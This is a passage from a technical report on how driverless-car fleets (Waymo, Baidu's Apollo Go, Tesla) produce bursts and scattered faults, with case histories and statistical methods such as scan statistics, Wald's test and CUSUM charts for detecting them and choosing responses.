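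The effects on emergency services were serious. The SFCTA reports that at least 63 cars had to be retrieved by hand, an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and Waymo cars blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* adds that emergency personnel in one case waited on hold for 53 minutes before reaching a Waymo representative. San Francisco cautioned in its own filing that its records cannot fully show the effect on emergency response.

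Waymo paused the service the same day, but its account does not include the time, so we know only that the delay was some hours at most. It is also unclear who acted first. Waymo describes the pause as its own decision, made as officials urged residents to stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he called a Waymo chief executive on Saturday and asked for the cars to be removed immediately, and The San Francisco Standard (2025) raised the possibility that Waymo was acting on that request.

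Good evidence supports the backlog of requests as the cause, though the detailed explanation comes from Waymo. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like a failure of operational management, not of the software in the cars. That fits Waymo's explanation, but a car that waits for an answer in the middle of a junction does so because engineers designed it that way.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Reuters cites a traffic police officer's figure of at least 100 cars. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a report published 100 days later, gives about 80 to 100, on main roads that included the city's second and third ring roads. Some drivers behind them could not stop in time, and there were several rear-end collisions. Police reported no injuries.

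The police learned of the stoppage from callers. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours and couldn't get effective help through the SOS button or the rear-seat screen phone, so the traffic police had to step in. Baidu's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had suspended Apollo Go throughout Wuhan, which means the first restriction came within about a day. The service was still suspended on 9 July.

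The cause in Wuhan is less certain. Police called it a "system failure", and the investigation was still open when Reuters reported. 凤凰网科技 reported that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which activated a "minimal risk strategy" that made them stop where they were. It does not explain why the connection broke. If this account is right, a measure meant to protect one car in trouble became dangerous when it stopped dozens of cars in fast traffic. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, requires driving systems to use their own onboard systems to handle unstable communication or a failure of remote assistance.

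### School buses and the release of August 2025

Waymo cars began to pass stopped school buses after a software update with no obvious connection to school buses. The update, released on 20 August 2025, reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how this change interacted with an existing feature that kept cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. When a car had stopped, or was stopping, for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, the software then classified the car as obstructing that bus or another priority vehicle. The car moved off to clear the way while children might still be crossing.

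The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, and the new prediction method caused it only through the feature, so separate tests of each could have passed. The time of year may also have mattered, because Waymo presumably tested the August release over the summer, when few school buses run. Waymo does not mention this in its filing.

The first known event occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's field monitoring detected it, but the company identified it as the first event from this fault only in hindsight. In October, engineers examining a rise in the number of cars passing school buses found the behaviour and developed a fix. On 30 October, the Field Safety Committee decided to release it ahead of the normal schedule. The cars received it between 5 and 17 November, beginning 44 days after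 the first known event.

People outside Waymo noticed the problem at about the same time. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of one case in September and that a media report led NHTSA to open its inquiry. The inquiry began on 17 October, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Unlike most observers of robotaxis, the Austin school district has cameras on at least some of its buses that film cars passing an extended stop arm. The district documented 19 cases, one of them moments after a student had crossed in front of the car.

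Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions. NHTSA estimated that the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week at the time, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. A million-mile test under the same conditions would have had about a 57% chance of producing at least one citation, by the calculation for a rare fault. The chance of at least one illegal pass would be higher, because not every illegal pass leads to a citation.

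Waymo's count does not match Austin's, but the two cover different events. Waymo counted citations that it attributed to one behaviour in any city, while Austin counted every illegal pass of its own buses, whatever the cause. The difference may include passes that drew no citation, passes caused by other faults, and passes after the update, which did not end the problem.

The filing lists no operating restriction. The Robot Report notes that Austin asked Waymo to stop driving while Austin's school buses were loading and unloading. This restriction would have been fairly easy to define, since the buses run at known hours, and it would have protected children during the weeks when engineers were still looking for the cause.

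### Gates and chains

Waymo's longest run of scattered incidents consisted of collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers across the road. The software either detected these barriers poorly or responded wrongly after detecting them, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) does not distinguish between the two. NHTSA asked Waymo in May 2024 about seven collisions between 4 December 2022 and 25 April 2024. Waymo later disclosed nine more, between 28 February and 11 December 2024. The 16 collisions spanned just over two years and caused no injuries.

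The collisions were about seven weeks apart on average, but they were unevenly spaced. The seven on NHTSA's list averaged 85 days apart, and the nine on Waymo's averaged 36. A growing fleet would encounter more gates, which may explain some of the difference. The lists also differ in how they were compiled, and they overlap in time, so NHTSA's list was incomplete for at least part of the period it covers.

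Waymo stated that its internal safety processes had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement, and that updates were in progress when NHTSA opened its evaluation on 13 May 2024. If so, Waymo noticed the problem before NHTSA did, but the filing gives no date for when it noticed. The filing also lists no operating restriction, which is understandable because gates and chains can be almost anywhere, and a fleet cannot avoid them all without giving up much of its service area.

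Waymo released the software it counts as the remedy on 7 November 2024, about 23 months after the first collision on the list, and the whole fleet had it by 26 December. The last of the 16 collisions happened during that rollout, and Waymo did not state which version the car was running. The company claimed only that the release "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions. In May 2025, when every affected car had been running the new software for four months, Waymo decided on a recall to meet its reporting obligations.

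### Faults that led to a recall after one incident

Waymo has also acted on single incidents, which cannot show whether a fault's incidents would have clustered or been spread out over time. If incidents follow a Poisson process, the exact 95% interval for the expected number after observing one runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the operator may have seen an extremely rare event or the first of several.

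On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) places the event in San Antonio during severe weather. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) makes clear that the error was in planning, not perception, because on faster roads the software might slow for such a flood but not stop.

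The same day, Waymo used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to restrict driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. The Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, the shortest delay in any of the filings, while the permanent software was still in development. Flooding is unusually well suited to this kind of restriction because weather forecasts and maps show in advance where it is likely, so the operator can act before it understands the software's error.

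On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at the line of a junction where police were directing traffic, after an officer signalled it to stop. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors, the junction looked clear, and the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian summary of the recall filing 26E087, concludes that the software had not retained the officer's instruction once the officer was out of sight.

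Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September, about four months after the collision. The summary mentions no operating restriction. According to the summary, the recall became public late partly because Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how the cars should handle manual traffic control. The summary does not show who first noticed the fault, though police were directing traffic at the junction when the collision happened.

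NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* describes a faster fix. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley during a low-speed pullover. The recall covered software from before a release of 29 May, eight days later, and maps from before an update of 4 June. Fixes prompted by a single collision have therefore taken from about a week to several months to reach the fleet. It is probably easier to teach a car to avoid a fixed pole than to remember an instruction from someone it can no longer see.

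### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in cars that consumers own

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes in privately owned cars. The driver has to watch the road and take over when the software makes a mistake, so it is not an automated driving system (ADS). A flaw in it can still be present in every car with the same version. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations with the software engaged, including cars that ran red lights or drove into the wrong lane. Several of the red-light cases happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla made a change for that location. The junction acted as a shared trigger for these cases, although the software was in use across the country.

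The reports came from owners, the media and the crash reports that Tesla has to file, so the record depends on who chose to complain. If a driver brakes in time, no incident occurs, and the manufacturer may never learn why the driver braked. When NHTSA closed an earlier investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it also found that Tesla received data mainly on crashes in which an airbag or similar device had fired. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that US police record. These gaps make it impossible to work out when the first incident in this case happened or how long afterward the first restriction came.

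### How far the record can be trusted

Most recorded bursts involved no collision, so an operator that looked only at crashes would have missed them. Rivers reports that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in bursts on 19 April and 18 May 2026 and, after the fix, three times on 9 November. Neither these entries nor the San Francisco stoppage led to a recorded collision. Collisions were recorded only in the towed-pickup and Wuhan bursts, and in Wuhan other drivers ran into the stationary cars.

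The gate and chain incidents were all collisions, which may be because scattered faults tend to go unnoticed until a car hits something. Seven cars in a closed lane on one day are hard to overlook, but a single car that passes too close to a gate attracts no attention unless it hits the gate. Scattered faults that nobody has connected are missing from the record, so the cases below cannot show how common the two patterns are.

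Much of the record also comes from one operator, Waymo, which files detailed reports. According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), Waymo cars were in 536 (about 94%) of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026 up to 19 November. A large part of that share is due to how much Waymo drives. For Wuhan, by contrast, even the number of cars is approximate, and the cause comes from a news report. Other companies may have fewer known faults only because they drive fewer miles or disclose less.

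| Case | Trigger | Software's error | Dates and count | Who noticed first | First incident to first restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup, Phoenix | Pickup on tow, backwards and at an angle | Wrong prediction of its movement | 2 collisions minutes apart, 11 December 2023 | Apparently Waymo | No restriction listed; new software after 9 days |
| Freeway work zones, Phoenix and Bay Area | Closed ramps and coned-off lanes | Missed the zone or put other hazards first | 1 on 11 April, 5 on 19 April, 7 on 18 May 2026 | Not stated | At least 9 days |
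| San Francisco stoppage | Dark traffic lights in a power cut | Cars waited for overloaded remote staff | Nearly 1,600 long stops, 20 December 2025 | Unclear | Hours |
| Wuhan stoppage | Lost link to the cloud platform, by one account | Cars stopped in their lanes | About 80 to 100 cars or more, 31 March 2026 | Callers to the police | Within about a day |
| School buses | Bus stopped with lights flashing or stop arm out | Moved off to avoid obstructing a priority vehicle | 12 citations, 25 September to 14 November 2025; first known event 22 September | Waymo's monitoring; outsiders at about the same time | No restriction listed; new software after 44 days |
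| Gates and chains | Barrier across the road | Poor detection or wrong response | 16 collisions, December 2022 to December 2024 | Waymo, by its own account | No restriction listed; remedy after 23 months |
| Flooded road, San Antonio | Deep water on a faster road | Slowed but did not stop | 1 event, 20 April 2026 | Not stated | Same day |
| Officer's hand signals | Officer hidden by passing traffic | Moved off after losing sight of the officer | 1 collision, 8 May 2026 | Not stated | No restriction reported; new software after about 4 months |
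| Tesla Full Self-Driving | Traffic lights and lane markings, among others | Traffic violations under human supervision | 58 reports when NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025 | Owners, media and crash reports | Cannot be calculated |

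## Detecting a burst within minutes or hours

A burst can be over before anyone has looked at its first incident. Waymo's freeway restrictions of April and May 2026 came after cars had already driven into closed lanes. To limit a burst in progress, an operator has to impose a restriction within hours of the first incident, and sometimes within minutes.

### From the first incident to a restriction

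The car must upload a recording of the event, a person must review it, the operator must compare it with other recent events, an alarm must go off if too many of them are alike, and somebody must restrict the fleet's driving.

Perren, Balcombe and colleagues (2022) describe a similar chain in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*. They designed it for the UK Department for Transport with low-speed driverless shuttles in mind. The manufacturer identifies an event, retrieves the vehicle's data, checks whether a risky event or a traffic violation occurred, classifies it and investigates its causes. Severe events go to the regulator immediately, and the rest go into periodic reports that show trends.

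A burst alarm cannot depend on knowing the cause, which can take weeks to find. A reviewer can usually tell within minutes that a car has driven past a ramp closure sign, and that label is enough to match the event with another like it.

Some faults are hard to detect quickly because the car may not upload a recording of them. Cars typically save a recording when they register something abnormal, such as hard braking or an impact. A car that fails to recognise a closed lane registers nothing abnormal when it enters one. Because on-board event recording has limits, Perren and colleagues recommend additional ways of finding events. Passengers, police and remote staff can report them. A car that has lost its connection cannot upload anything, so an operator should also treat a sudden loss of contact with many cars as an event.

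BMW's review process for its traffic-jam system is the most explicit. Werling and colleagues describe a dedicated team that works around the clock and analyses every "minimum risk manoeuvre" in the fleet, which a car performs to reach a safer state when it cannot continue driving normally. If these manoeuvres cluster unexpectedly in one region or on one stretch of road, BMW's preset criteria require an immediate shutdown there. This saves time because staff do not have to convene a committee. BMW reports that its fleet is performing within the expected range, so a real burst has probably not tested the procedure yet.

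### What each delay costs

If the incidents in a burst are about equally harmful, the total harm depends on how many occur before the restriction takes effect:

further incidents ≈ incidents per hour × (detection delay + response time)

Detection delay runs from the first incident to the alarm, and response time runs from the alarm until the cars change their behavior. The closed ramp in the earlier example produces three incidents an hour, or 24 over eight hours. Suppose the alarm requires two events, and uploading, reviewing and comparing an event takes 15 minutes. The second event comes 20 minutes after the first on average, so the alarm goes off about 35 minutes after the first incident. If diverting the cars takes another 25 minutes, about three more incidents occur after the first. An operator that waits until the next morning to review its events would have all 24 incidents.

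Waiting for a second event before raising the alarm adds one incident however fast the burst is, because a faster burst produces that event sooner. Processing and response time adds more incidents when the burst is faster. If the alarm requires k events, the number of incidents after the first is about (k − 1) plus the hourly incident rate times the hours of processing and response. In the example, requiring a third event would add one incident, while an extra hour of processing would add three.

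Some bursts happen too fast for any human review. Two Waymo cars struck the same towed pickup within minutes of each other, and only an automatic warning from the first car to others nearby could have prevented the second collision.

### How many similar events are too many

The standard tool for detecting a burst is the scan statistic. It slides a window along a record of events, counts the events at each position, and measures how unusual the highest count is. The window can cover a period of time, or a period of time in a particular place.

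Two events within an hour can justify an alarm if the event type is rare. In the simplest case, events occur independently and at a constant rate. Suppose that rate is 0.5 a week across the fleet, or about 26 a year. The chance that another event follows within an hour of any one of them is 0.5/168, or about 0.003, so chance produces about 0.08 pairs a year, or one every 13 years. If a shared cause produces such a pair even once a year, about 93% of the pairs the operator sees will have a shared cause.

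However, operators watch many event types, and 100 types at the same baseline would produce about eight false alarms a year by chance alone.

| Alarm rule | Chance alarms a year, one event type | Chance alarms a year, 100 event types |
|---|---|---|
| Two events within an hour | 0.08 | 8 |
| Two events within an hour in the same one of 13 equally busy cities | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| Two events within a day | 1.8 | 180 |
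| Three events within a day | 0.06 | 6 |

Two events within a day happen too often by chance to be a useful alarm, but three within a day are about as rare as two within an hour. An operator can alarm on either three events in a day or two in an hour. Together these rules produce about 14 false alarms a year, and the one-day rule catches slower bursts that the one-hour rule would miss.

Epidemiologists express the same idea as a recurrence interval, the average time between equally strong signals when nothing is wrong. *Detection of Acute Hepatitis C Outbreaks in California Using SaTScan* gives the scale that New York City's health department uses. A cluster with an interval of 100 days to a year is weak, one to five years is moderate, five to ten years is strong, and anything longer is very strong. Across 100 types of event, chance produces two events of one type within an hour every 47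 days, which is too often to count as weak, although the same pair would count as very strong if only that type were monitored.

The baseline also changes as a fleet grows. If the number of cars doubles in the same cities, each event type becomes twice as frequent and chance pairs become four times as frequent, so false alarms rise from eight a year to about 31. If the fleet doubles by moving into new cities, and the alarm counts only events in the same city, false alarms double. Uneven driving also makes chance pairs more common. If the cars did all their driving in half the hours of the day, there would be twice as many chance pairs as at a constant rate.

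### Scanning a map

*A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues, 2005) presents a scan that looks for outbreaks in New York City's emergency department visits. The program draws circles of many sizes around hundreds of points on the map and combines each circle with periods of one to seven days ending on the latest day. For every combination, it compares the number of cases with an expected number, which is the area's share of all recent cases multiplied by the citywide total for those days.

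The same calculation works for a fleet. Suppose the cars recorded 600 events of a fairly common type in the past 30 days, 60 of them in Phoenix, and 20 of the 600 happened today. If today is an ordinary day in Phoenix, we would expect about two of those 20 (20 × 60/600) to have happened there. If six did, the strength of the evidence is (6/2)^6 × (594/598)^594, or about 13.5. The counts are therefore up to 13.5 times as likely if Phoenix has a raised rate today as if it does not.

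The scan checks thousands of overlapping windows, however, so one of them may well look that unusual by chance. Kulldorff and colleagues allow for this by shuffling the dates of the cases among their locations 999 times and finding the most extreme window each time. If the most extreme window in the real data ranks fifth among all 1,000, the chance of finding one so extreme without an outbreak is 0.5%. A daily scan with a threshold of 5% gives one false alarm every 20 days on average for each illness it covers.

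They tested the method on a year of visits for diarrhoea, with a threshold that should produce one false alarm a year. The strongest signal was a cluster of 63 cases over two days in the southern Bronx and northern Manhattan, where 35 were expected. A citywide outbreak, probably of rotavirus, began immediately afterwards. A cruder method, which used the count from a week earlier as the expected number, gave at least one "significant" signal on every day of the year.

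The method compares places with one another, so it cannot detect a rise that happens everywhere at once, as it would after a faulty release. An operator therefore also needs a count for the whole fleet. Circles are bad at finding long, narrow clusters, such as Kulldorff and colleagues' example of an outbreak along Broadway. A closed freeway has the same shape, so measuring distance along the road would probably work better for cars.

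Missing data caused several highly significant false signals when New York first used the method. In a fleet, a network failure that hid one city's events would lower the expected numbers everywhere else, so the other cities would appear to have too many events. Health departments cannot know everywhere their patients have been, but an operator knows where each of its cars has been and can calculate the expected numbers from exposure. Kulldorff and colleagues think a scan with good exposure data would perform better than theirs.

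A map adds little for very rare events. The method would not have detected three cases of anthrax, and an operator is better off with the simple rule of flagging any two events within an hour.

### The price of a false alarm

*Multistate analysis of prospective Legionnaires' disease cluster detection using SaTScan, 2011–2015* shows how a sensitive threshold can give staff many signals to investigate that may be false. Researchers simulated a running scan on records from ten US states and got 39 signals, most with only a handful of cases. None matched a cluster that health departments had found by traditional means. Some may have been real outbreaks that the departments missed, but in live use staff would have had to investigate all 39.

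The number of false alarms a fleet operator can accept depends on the response each one triggers. Eight a year cause little disruption if each leads only to a short detour around one ramp while somebody checks a recording. The disruption is serious if each one suspends service in a city, and after a few suspensions the staff may start to ignore the alarm. It makes sense to set a low threshold for mild responses that are easy to undo and a much higher one for drastic responses.

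### When one event is enough

An operator should act after a single event if it killed or seriously injured somebody, or easily could have. It should also do so if the trigger is still in place and more of its cars are heading there.

Suppose that every hour six of the fleet's cars reach a ramp closed for construction, and the first drives in. The operator does not yet know how likely the next car is to make the same mistake, but even a one-in-ten chance would mean an expected 0.6 further incidents an hour. Sending the cars on a ten-minute detour would add a total of one hour of driving for each hour the detour is in place. Waiting for more evidence would avoid the extra driving but risk another car entering the construction site.

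The case for acting is weaker when the trigger disappeared within seconds and could reappear anywhere, as with the police officer hidden by passing traffic. A restriction would have to cover every junction. Unless the outcome was severe, slower tests that add up counts over weeks or months are better suited to such a fault.

Flooding meets the conditions well, because deep water stays for hours and a storm puts it on many roads at once. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo described one event in April 2026 that led to restrictions the same day. EVwire (2026) reports that another empty Waymo car had entered high water elsewhere in San Antonio earlier that month and had to be recovered. The event in the recall report may therefore have been the second warning, though it is unclear whether both cars made the same error.

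### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warn or reroute other cars | The trigger stays in one known place | Short detours |
| Close an area | Triggers are spread over one district or city | Lost rides, and passengers who need another way home |
| Restrict a road type or weather | The trigger could appear anywhere of one kind | Longer rides and more driving on other roads |
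| Return to the earlier release | The fault came with the newest release | Older faults come back |
| Stop the fleet | The fault could cause serious harm anywhere | Blocked roads and overloaded remote staff |

Rerouting works even before anyone understands the fault. The operator marks a closed ramp on its cars' shared map, and they take another route. Rerouting does not work for a moving trigger such as a towed pickup. A warning can also change how the cars behave without diverting them. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo began to give its cars information about regional outages so that they would pass dark traffic lights more decisively.

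Closing an area to automated driving affects a robotaxi operator more than it affects BMW, because a BMW owner can drive through the area manually but a robotaxi has no driver to take over. EVwire reports that Waymo suspended service in San Antonio after the April flood, in addition to the weather and map restrictions on the rest of the fleet.

A restriction on a road type can last for weeks. Waymo's freeway restriction of May 2026 lasted 37 days, until the cars began to return to freeways on 25 June, according to the filing with NHTSA. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) points out that losing the freeways in California could change the cars' routes, the length of rides and their cost compared with Uber or Lyft. The restriction also has a safety drawback, because the diverted cars drive more miles on city streets, where they meet more pedestrians and junctions.

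Restrictions can also be too narrow or end too soon. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo tightened its flood restrictions in April, but paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Waymo lifted its own freeway restriction in June. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo now has to satisfy the regulator before it can return to those freeways.

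Returning to the earlier release helps only if that release did not have the fault. It probably would have helped in the school bus case, since the behaviour first appeared with the August 2025 release. Waymo developed a correction instead and did not mention going back in its filing. For the freeway fault, there may have been no unaffected version to return to, because the recall covers systems produced as far back as March 2022. Going back also restores any faults the newer release repaired.

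### Why stopping every car can be dangerous

Stopping the whole fleet in response to a serious fault can cause more harm than the fault if the cars stop where they are. During the Wuhan stoppage, passengers got out in the middle of traffic, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). If other vehicles hit only one in a hundred stopped cars, a command that froze 1,000 cars in their lanes would cause ten collisions. The freeway bursts in April and May each produced fewer than ten incidents, none of which involved a collision.

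Smith's commentary on the San Francisco power cut, *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, raises further problems. Some stalled robotaxis blocked others, so freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for an operator that handles each car separately. A poor system for sorting and assigning requests for remote help makes delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. If the power cut had also taken down the mobile network, remote staff could not have helped.

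Smith has also long argued for a stricter definition of the "minimal risk condition", the state a car should reach when it cannot complete its trip. Smith thinks a car should not qualify as highly automated if it pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not.

A safer instruction is to leave the road gradually. In San Francisco, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. This keeps lanes open and spreads out the work of remote staff, but it takes longer and assumes that the cars can still pull over safely. One of Waymo's recalls followed a car's collision with a utility pole while pulling over. The cars also need a way to leave the road without a connection, since losing the connection may be the reason they have to stop.

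### Releasing new software in stages

An operator can also limit a burst in advance by installing a new version on a small fraction f of the fleet and extending it only if nothing goes wrong. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes this practice, called canary deployment, as standard in software engineering. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) covers tools that repeat a statistical test as the new version reaches more users and automatically restore the old version if a measurement gets too bad.

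If a faulty release would cause r incidents an hour on the whole fleet, it causes about f × r an hour when it runs on only a fraction f of the fleet, so the burst has about f times as many incidents over the same period. But the smaller group of vehicles also collects evidence more slowly. The table assumes a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and a new version that runs on 5% of it for one week, or 200,000 miles.

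| One incident per | Expected incidents in a week, whole fleet | Expected incidents in a week, 5% of the fleet | Chance that the 5% stage exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 400 | 20 | Nearly 100% |
| 100,000 miles | 40 | 2 | 86% |
| 1 million miles | 4 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10 million miles | 0.4 | 0.02 | 2% |

Releasing to 5% of the fleet first works very well against the badly faulty releases that would cause a large burst, but it does little against rare faults. By the rule of three, a week without incidents at that stage only rules out rates above one per 67,000 miles, and ruling out rates above one per 10 million miles would take nearly three years without incidents. Staging does not help at all with faults already in the earlier version or with the failure of a service that both versions use.

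If the first cars to get a new version all drive in one city, the operator cannot easily tell whether a high incident rate comes from the version, the city or a week of bad weather. Spreading them evenly among cars with the old version makes the comparison fair, but it can hide a fault that causes bursts of incidents. If ten of the fleet's cars pass a closed ramp and 10% of the fleet has the new version, only one of the ten is likely to have it. The operator then sees a single incident, and the burst appears only after the full release.

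NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) gives the timetable of a staged release that worked, although the software was for driver assistance and not an ADS. Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to a limited group of owners testing its Full Self-Driving beta. The next morning, owners began to report false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the release on cars that had not installed it. On the others, it switched off the two features, restored an earlier version, or both.

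By that evening Tesla's engineers could reproduce the fault, which arose when a car woke from certain standby modes, and the company began releasing a corrected version on Monday morning. Tesla received 39 reports that may relate to the fault, from a group of 11,728 cars, and knew of no crashes. The fault was easy to catch because its trigger was common and drivers noticed the braking at once.

Waymo's school bus fault was harder to catch. The August release took about three and a half weeks to reach most of the fleet, and the first known event came only after that. Waymo has not stated how many cars had the software during those weeks. If 10% of the cars had it and the fleet drove 2 million miles a week, those cars covered about 0.7 million miles. At the later rate of roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, they had a 54% chance of receiving none.

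Waymo also released the correction in stages, according to its filing with NHTSA. This is a sensible precaution in case the correction contains a mistake, but it leaves the old fault in the cars still waiting for the update. The last citation that Waymo linked to the fault came during this rollout, presumably for a car that had not yet been updated. An operator can reduce this risk by restricting the waiting cars, for example by keeping them away from school bus routes when the buses run.

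## Detecting a scattered fault from counts that build up slowly

A scattered fault produces no cluster of incidents that would trigger a burst alarm. Its incidents occur one at a time among the many a fleet has anyway, and the only sign may be that one type of incident has become more common than it should be.

### A small rise inside a large total

Suppose a fleet has 100 reportable incidents a month. If they occur independently, as in a Poisson process, chance alone moves the monthly total up or down by about 10, the square root of 100. A fault that adds two incidents a month does not stand out in that total. But if both incidents are of a type that normally occurs twice a month, the count for that type doubles.

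The excess grows in proportion to time, while chance variation grows only with the square root of time, so the fault would eventually be detectable even in the total. The excess would reach twice the chance variation after 100 months in the total, but after only two months in the count for its own type.

The invented total is the right order of magnitude. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, counted 648 Waymo crashes in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between June 2025 and April 2026, or about 59 a month.

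Counting incidents by type helps only if the labels are correct. Operators have recordings, but outsiders mostly have the short narratives that operators send to NHTSA. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read these narratives and assign crash types. The model's answers agreed with the reports' own coded fields in 74% of the crashes where Jang could check them. Agreement on who hit whom was higher, at 87%, but the model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact areas showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle. Jang attributes this to the model adopting the framing of the operators who write the narratives. Crashes in which the automated car hits something are the most likely to come from a fault, so this error hides the most useful evidence.

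### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A single statistical check at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but an operator looking for a scattered fault has to check repeatedly as incidents come in. If 52 weekly checks each used separate data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93%. Running totals overlap from week to week, so the true figure is lower, but it rises with every check, and an operator who kept testing at the 5% level indefinitely would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

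Checking once a year would avoid the problem but leave the fault on the road until the next check. Better methods set a higher threshold to account for the repeated checks. The examples below all assume a type of incident that normally occurs 0.5 times a week and a fault that raises the rate to 1.5 times a week.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that compares two rates chosen in advance, one normal and one raised. Each week, the analyst calculates how many times likelier the incidents so far are at the raised rate than at the normal one. With rates of 0.5 and 1.5, the ratio after w weeks and c incidents is 3^c × e^(−w). The raised rate makes each incident three times as likely, but it also predicts one more incident per week, so quiet weeks count against it. The logarithm of the ratio is a simple score:

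score = 1.10 × c − w

Each incident adds 1.10 points to the score, and each week subtracts one. The analyst raises an alarm if the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α), where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and β the accepted chance of missing the raised rate. If the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), the analyst accepts the normal rate and stops. With both chances at 5%, the limits are 2.94 and −2.94. *Cytoreductive Surgery and Hyperthermic Intraperitoneal Chemotherapy for Peritoneal Surface Malignancies* applies the same test to the results of an abdominal cancer operation, with both error rates at 5%, to look for a 1.4-fold increase in the odds of serious complications.

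The result depends heavily on which raised rate the analyst picks. If a fault lifts the rate from 0.5 to 0.8 a week, a 60% increase, the score falls by 0.12 a week on average, and the test will probably accept the normal rate. The test also stops once it accepts the normal rate, although the next software release may contain a new fault.

### The maximized test from vaccine safety

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention run a project called the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which analyses health records every week for side effects of new vaccines. Nobody knows beforehand how much a vaccine might raise the risk, so the project uses a maximized version of Wald's test, which Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, explain in detail. If a fault multiplies the normal rate by R, the score after c observed and μ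 expected incidents is (1 − R)μ + c·ln R. The maximized test uses whichever R fits the data best, which is c/μ. Substituting it gives

score = (μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ)

when c is greater than μ, and zero otherwise. Seven incidents where two were to be expected give (2 − 7) + 7 × ln 3.5, or 3.77.

The analyst compares the score with a critical value that limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole period of surveillance. A longer period allows more checks, so it needs a higher value. Kulldorff and Silva measure the period by the number of incidents expected if nothing is wrong. Their critical value is 3.63 for 20 expected incidents, 3.72 for 30 and 3.775 for 40. At 0.5 expected incidents a week, these periods last 40, 60 and 80 weeks. Seven incidents against two expected give a score of 3.769, which would raise an alarm under the two shorter plans but fall just short under the longest.

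Checking a count repeatedly requires stronger evidence to raise an alarm. In a single check of a large count, the incidents need to be about four times as likely at the best-fitting rate as at the normal one. With repeated checks over a period in which 20 incidents are expected, they need to be about 38 times as likely. The published thresholds assume continuous monitoring, so an operator that checks weekly has slightly fewer false alarms than the stated 5%.

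### The cumulative sum chart

Factories have long used the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to notice small, lasting changes in a process. For a weekly count x, the chart keeps one number:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

A cumulative sum chart keeps a running total, S. Each week it adds the number of incidents and subtracts an allowance k, with S never falling below zero. It raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. The best k for detecting a rise from 0.5 to 1.5 incidents a week is (1.5 − 0.5)/ln(1.5/0.5), or 0.91. The weekly count minus this k equals the score in Wald's sequential test divided by ln(1.5/0.5), or 1.10. Wald's test stops when it accepts the normal rate, whereas the chart starts again from zero.

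*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes the usual trade-off, in which a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. If the rate stays at 0.5 a week, a threshold of 4 produces a false alarm at most about once every five years, and a threshold of 5 at most about once every 14 years.

### One series through all three

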